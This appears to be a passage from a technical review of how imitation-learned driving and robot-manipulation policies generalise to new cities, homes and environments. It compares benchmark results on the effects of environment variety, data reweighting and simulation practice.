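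*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two cities for a benchmark called CityTransfer-Bench, in which models are trained on Singapore and tested on Boston. The benchmark covers planning as well as recognising objects and road layout. *CityGen* also tries a remedy: it keeps the road layout and vehicle positions from a Singapore recording but generates new images in the style of unlabelled Boston video.

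| Result in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore | Singapore plus Boston-style images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 16.5 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Road-layout segmentation (overlap with the truth) | 76.0 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Distance from the human path | 0.871 m | 1.045 m | 0.984 m |
| Collision rate | 0.373% | 0.442% | 0.350% |

Training on both cities supplied more than twice as many samples as training on Singapore alone (28,130 against 12,435), so geography is not the only difference between them. The collision rates are also noisy. When Qian and colleagues halved the real training data for their method, the rate fell further, to 0.333%. The generated images change only the appearance of a scene and keep Singapore's road layouts, so a planner can't learn from them to drive on the right.

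Without Boston data, the overlap score for road layout fell by 43%, but the planned paths were, surprisingly, only 20% further from the human's. One explanation is that the planning test depends little on what the cameras show. In the comparison by Yasarla and colleagues on the mixed-city test, a planner with no cameras, given only the car's own motion and a navigation command, planned paths that were on average 0.66 metres from the human's. VAD-T, which had cameras but no information about the car's motion, averaged 0.91 metres.

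### A planner that cannot see the traffic

Newer benchmarks were meant to close this loophole. To test whether they do, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera input of a planner called DrivoR with stored views from earlier drives. At each location, the planner retrieved up to ten views from within 20 metres, all from the training data. These could show the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the current traffic or the current colour of a traffic light.

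| Test | With cameras | With memories | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| HUGSIM-nuScenes, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with extra vehicles inserted | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, routes completed successfully | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

On NAVSIMv1, which uses nuPlan recordings, the planner without a view of the traffic came within three points of the one with cameras. The test requires only a single four-second trajectory, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver had already begun to brake, and the memory of a crossing ahead is then enough for the planner to keep braking. The planner also drove cautiously in places that are usually busy.

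Bench2Drive is much harder to pass in this way because it runs in closed loop in CARLA, a driving simulator, over longer routes that start from a standstill. But closed-loop testing alone is not enough. The gap on HUGSIM-nuScenes, also a closed-loop test, was small, perhaps because its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes.

These results raise a more direct question about transfer. A planner with cameras might also score well by memorising the test locations, since training and test drives on these benchmarks largely share the same streets. Löwens and colleagues tested this by retraining the camera-based planner without the places used in the test:

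- Without Pittsburgh in training, the score in Pittsburgh on NAVSIMv2, a harder version of NAVSIM, was 42.7. With Pittsburgh included it was 39.0.
- Without Towns 11 and 13 of Bench2Drive, the driving score in those towns was 61.2, compared with 61.0 when they were included. The success rate was 27.7%, compared with 24.1%.

Both retrained planners used about 80% of the original training data. There is no obvious reason why removing relevant data should help, so the increases are probably due to chance. But the results don't support the idea that the planner had memorised the locations.

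These results also seem to conflict with the cross-city failures. The most likely explanation is that the planner still had several similar places to learn from. Removing Pittsburgh left other American cities in the training data, and removing two of Bench2Drive's towns left ten from the same simulator. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, trained on one city and tested in another where traffic drives on the other side of the road. NAVSIM is also a weak test of how a planner reacts to traffic, which may hide some of the loss in Pittsburgh but doesn't explain the Bench2Drive result.

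### How success grows with the number of environments

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is the most thorough attempt to measure how many similar places are enough. The researchers recorded people performing tasks with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 environments, cloned a policy for each task, and ran the policies on a real robot in eight new environments with new objects. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad. A tester gave points for each stage of a task, and the total was rescaled so that a perfect score is 1.

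Let $S$ be the score and $M$ the number of training environments, each with its own object. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

$$1-S\approx\beta M^{\alpha},\qquad \ln(1-S)\approx\ln\beta+\alpha\ln M.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is negative. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the researchers fitted that line to six points, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 environments.

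For the mouse task, the measured score with 32 environment-object pairs was 0.933, and the line predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. These figures imply an exponent of about −0.53, so each doubling of the number of pairs removes about 30% of the remaining shortfall from a perfect score, and halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many pairs.

The prediction goes 37 times beyond the data, and the researchers left it for others to check. They acknowledge that some error may remain however many environments are added, but six data points are too few to estimate how much. If the remaining error were 0.02, the score could never reach 0.99.

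The pouring task is another reason for caution. Its score was 0.74 with 16 environments in one data collection and 0.92 with 32 in another. Taken together, these scores would mean that doubling the number of environments cut the shortfall by 70%. The two collections aren't directly comparable, but the jump suggests that results depend a good deal on which environments are sampled.

The evidence that the variety of environments matters more than the number of demonstrations is stronger. Adding environments still helped when the researchers held the total number of demonstrations constant, whereas adding demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 32 pairs, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. With 16 environments, recording four objects in each instead of one barely changed the pouring score (0.73 against 0.74).

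Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, using 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair. Success rates in new environments were between 85.0% and 92.5% across all four tasks. The paper concludes that such a policy works in any new environment, but the test covered only eight. For pouring water, the mean success rate was 85.0% with a standard deviation of 19.4 points between environments. With five runs in each, at least one environment must have had a success rate of 60% or less. The spread therefore matters as well as the mean to someone who needs the robot to work in one particular kitchen.

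Two details limit what the power law implies for imitation loss. The researchers found that squared error on held-out recordings often did not match performance on the robot, so they scored real runs. The result also depended on a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. With 32 pairs, the pouring score was 0.90 with this network and 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch. The robot therefore had a large source of visual variety besides its 32 environments.

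### What later studies add

Later work mostly supports the emphasis on variety. *Physical AI* calls the benefit of variety the most consistent finding about data for robot learning, though it adds that controlled studies are still rare. The survey also describes a study in which training on more kinds of simulated robot body helped with unseen bodies much more than adding data for a fixed set did. The best policy from that study worked on two real walking robots without further training.

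Other studies have used the same experimental design but have not checked the prediction of 1,191 pairs. *RoboPocket* (2026), which presents a phone-based system for collecting demonstrations, used 32 environments and 47 pairs of mouse and mouse pad, but tested in only three scenes. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) applied the approach to policies that receive a box drawn around the target object, and varied the number of objects instead of the number of environments.

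Training in more environments does not fix every weakness. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) argues that handling new places and moving precisely are largely separate problems, so a robot may recognise a socket in any kitchen and still fail to insert the plug. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a dataset of first-person video of skilled work, cites evidence that new backgrounds stop being a problem once the training data cover enough of them, while changes in camera position remain the hardest to handle.

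### Simulated rooms for a prosthetic hand

Simulated rooms are much easier to add than real ones. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated ten of them to train a prosthetic hand that closes by itself when its wrist camera shows an object within reach. The wearer moves the arm, and the policy controls only the fingers. When training covered eight rooms instead of two, success in two unseen rooms rose from 44.2% to 57.4%. The share of attempts in which the hand stayed open until it reached the object rose from 84.3% to 96.8%.

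Each room came with 200 demonstrations, so using eight rooms also quadrupled the data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The improvement is slower than in the real-robot study. If the shortfall followed a power law between these two points, each doubling of the number of rooms would remove about 13% of it.

Shi and colleagues then gave the real hand to 12 people without amputations, who tried to pick up five objects in three settings. They compared the simulation-trained policy with one trained on real recordings, all made at a white table.

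| Setting | Trained on real recordings | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Brown table | 98% | 90% |
| White table | 99% | 92% |
| Yellow table | 0% | 95% |

At the yellow table, the policy trained on real recordings closed the hand too early every time. In a test at only the brown and white tables, it would have done better than the other policy, even though one of those tables was new to it. This clearly shows that a good average, and even one successful transfer, can hide a complete failure elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for training in many rooms, because the two policies also differed in network design and in the source and number of their demonstrations.

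### Robots in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (2025) presents a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its developers tested robots on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were not in the training data. In all three, the robots consistently succeeded at putting items in drawers, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. For more controlled measurements, the developers built mock kitchens and bedrooms with unfamiliar objects and layouts.

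*HubEgo-100K* also varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of distinct training samples fixed. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 came close to one trained in the test environments. This agrees with the results for Pittsburgh and the Bench2Drive towns, where local data also added little once the planner had learned from enough other places.

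Three homes are still a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the earlier bound for held-out environments would allow a one-in-four chance that the next home is worse than all of them.

### More environments, new weights or practice?

Reweighting takes the least work of these options, because it needs no new recordings. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Antonelo, Couto and colleagues, 2025) cloned a driving policy from eight routes in one simulated town, giving each recorded moment a weight inversely proportional to how common its action was. The rarest action was pulling away when a light turned green. In a second town, the weighted policy had a driving score of 98 out of 100, compared with 34 for ordinary cloning, and never ran a red light.

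The weights favoured rare actions, not difficult towns, and there was only one training town. Ordinary cloning scored only 81 even in that town, so weighting partly corrected a poor fit to the training environment. The policy also received its own previous action as an input, which is known to encourage repeating it. Extra weight on moments when the driver changes action may have countered that tendency, though Antonelo and colleagues did not test this explanation. The simulated towns had no other vehicles or pedestrians.

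| What changed | Test | Before | After | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 training environments instead of 1 | Real robot pouring water, score out of 1 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 15 more places and their demonstrations |
| 8 training rooms instead of 2 | Simulated grasping, Shi and colleagues | 44.2% | 57.4% | Six more simulated rooms and their demonstrations |
| More weight on rare actions | Simulated driving, Antonelo and colleagues | 34 | 98 | No new data |
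| Practice on the new city's map | Boston to Singapore, Wang and colleagues | 42.3% | 87.3–94.3% | A map, a simulator and a reward |

These gains can't be ranked because the tasks, the scores and the quality of the starting policies all differ. Practice on the map produced the best-supported large gain in driving, but it requires knowing the destination in advance, so an engineer can't use it to prepare a robot for an unknown kitchen.

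Training in a different environment may still help. *DriveZero* used a policy trained in simulation to teach a second planner that relies only on cameras. In its tests, this planner learned more from the simulated policy's trajectories, which had varied destinations, than from human ones. The camera planner scored 95.3 on NAVSIMv1, above the human driver's 94.8, but a planner that can't see the traffic scores 91.1 on the same test. The camera planner also scored 46.6 on HUGSIM without training on that benchmark, which is better evidence of transfer because the test runs in closed loop.

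None of these studies tests the min-max objective in a new city, and none compares on the same task the effects of adding environments, changing their weights and adding practice. NOMAD, RoCA and CityTransfer-Bench each start from a single training city, where the worst-case loss and the average loss are the same. *Re-Mix* and *ProMix* reweighted groups of robot data, but their tests involved local demonstrations or robots already in the training data. A direct test would train policies with the min-max and average-loss objectives on the same recordings from several cities, then run them in closed loop in a city that neither had encountered. Repeating the test with one more training city, and again with practice in a simulator, would allow all three options to be compared.
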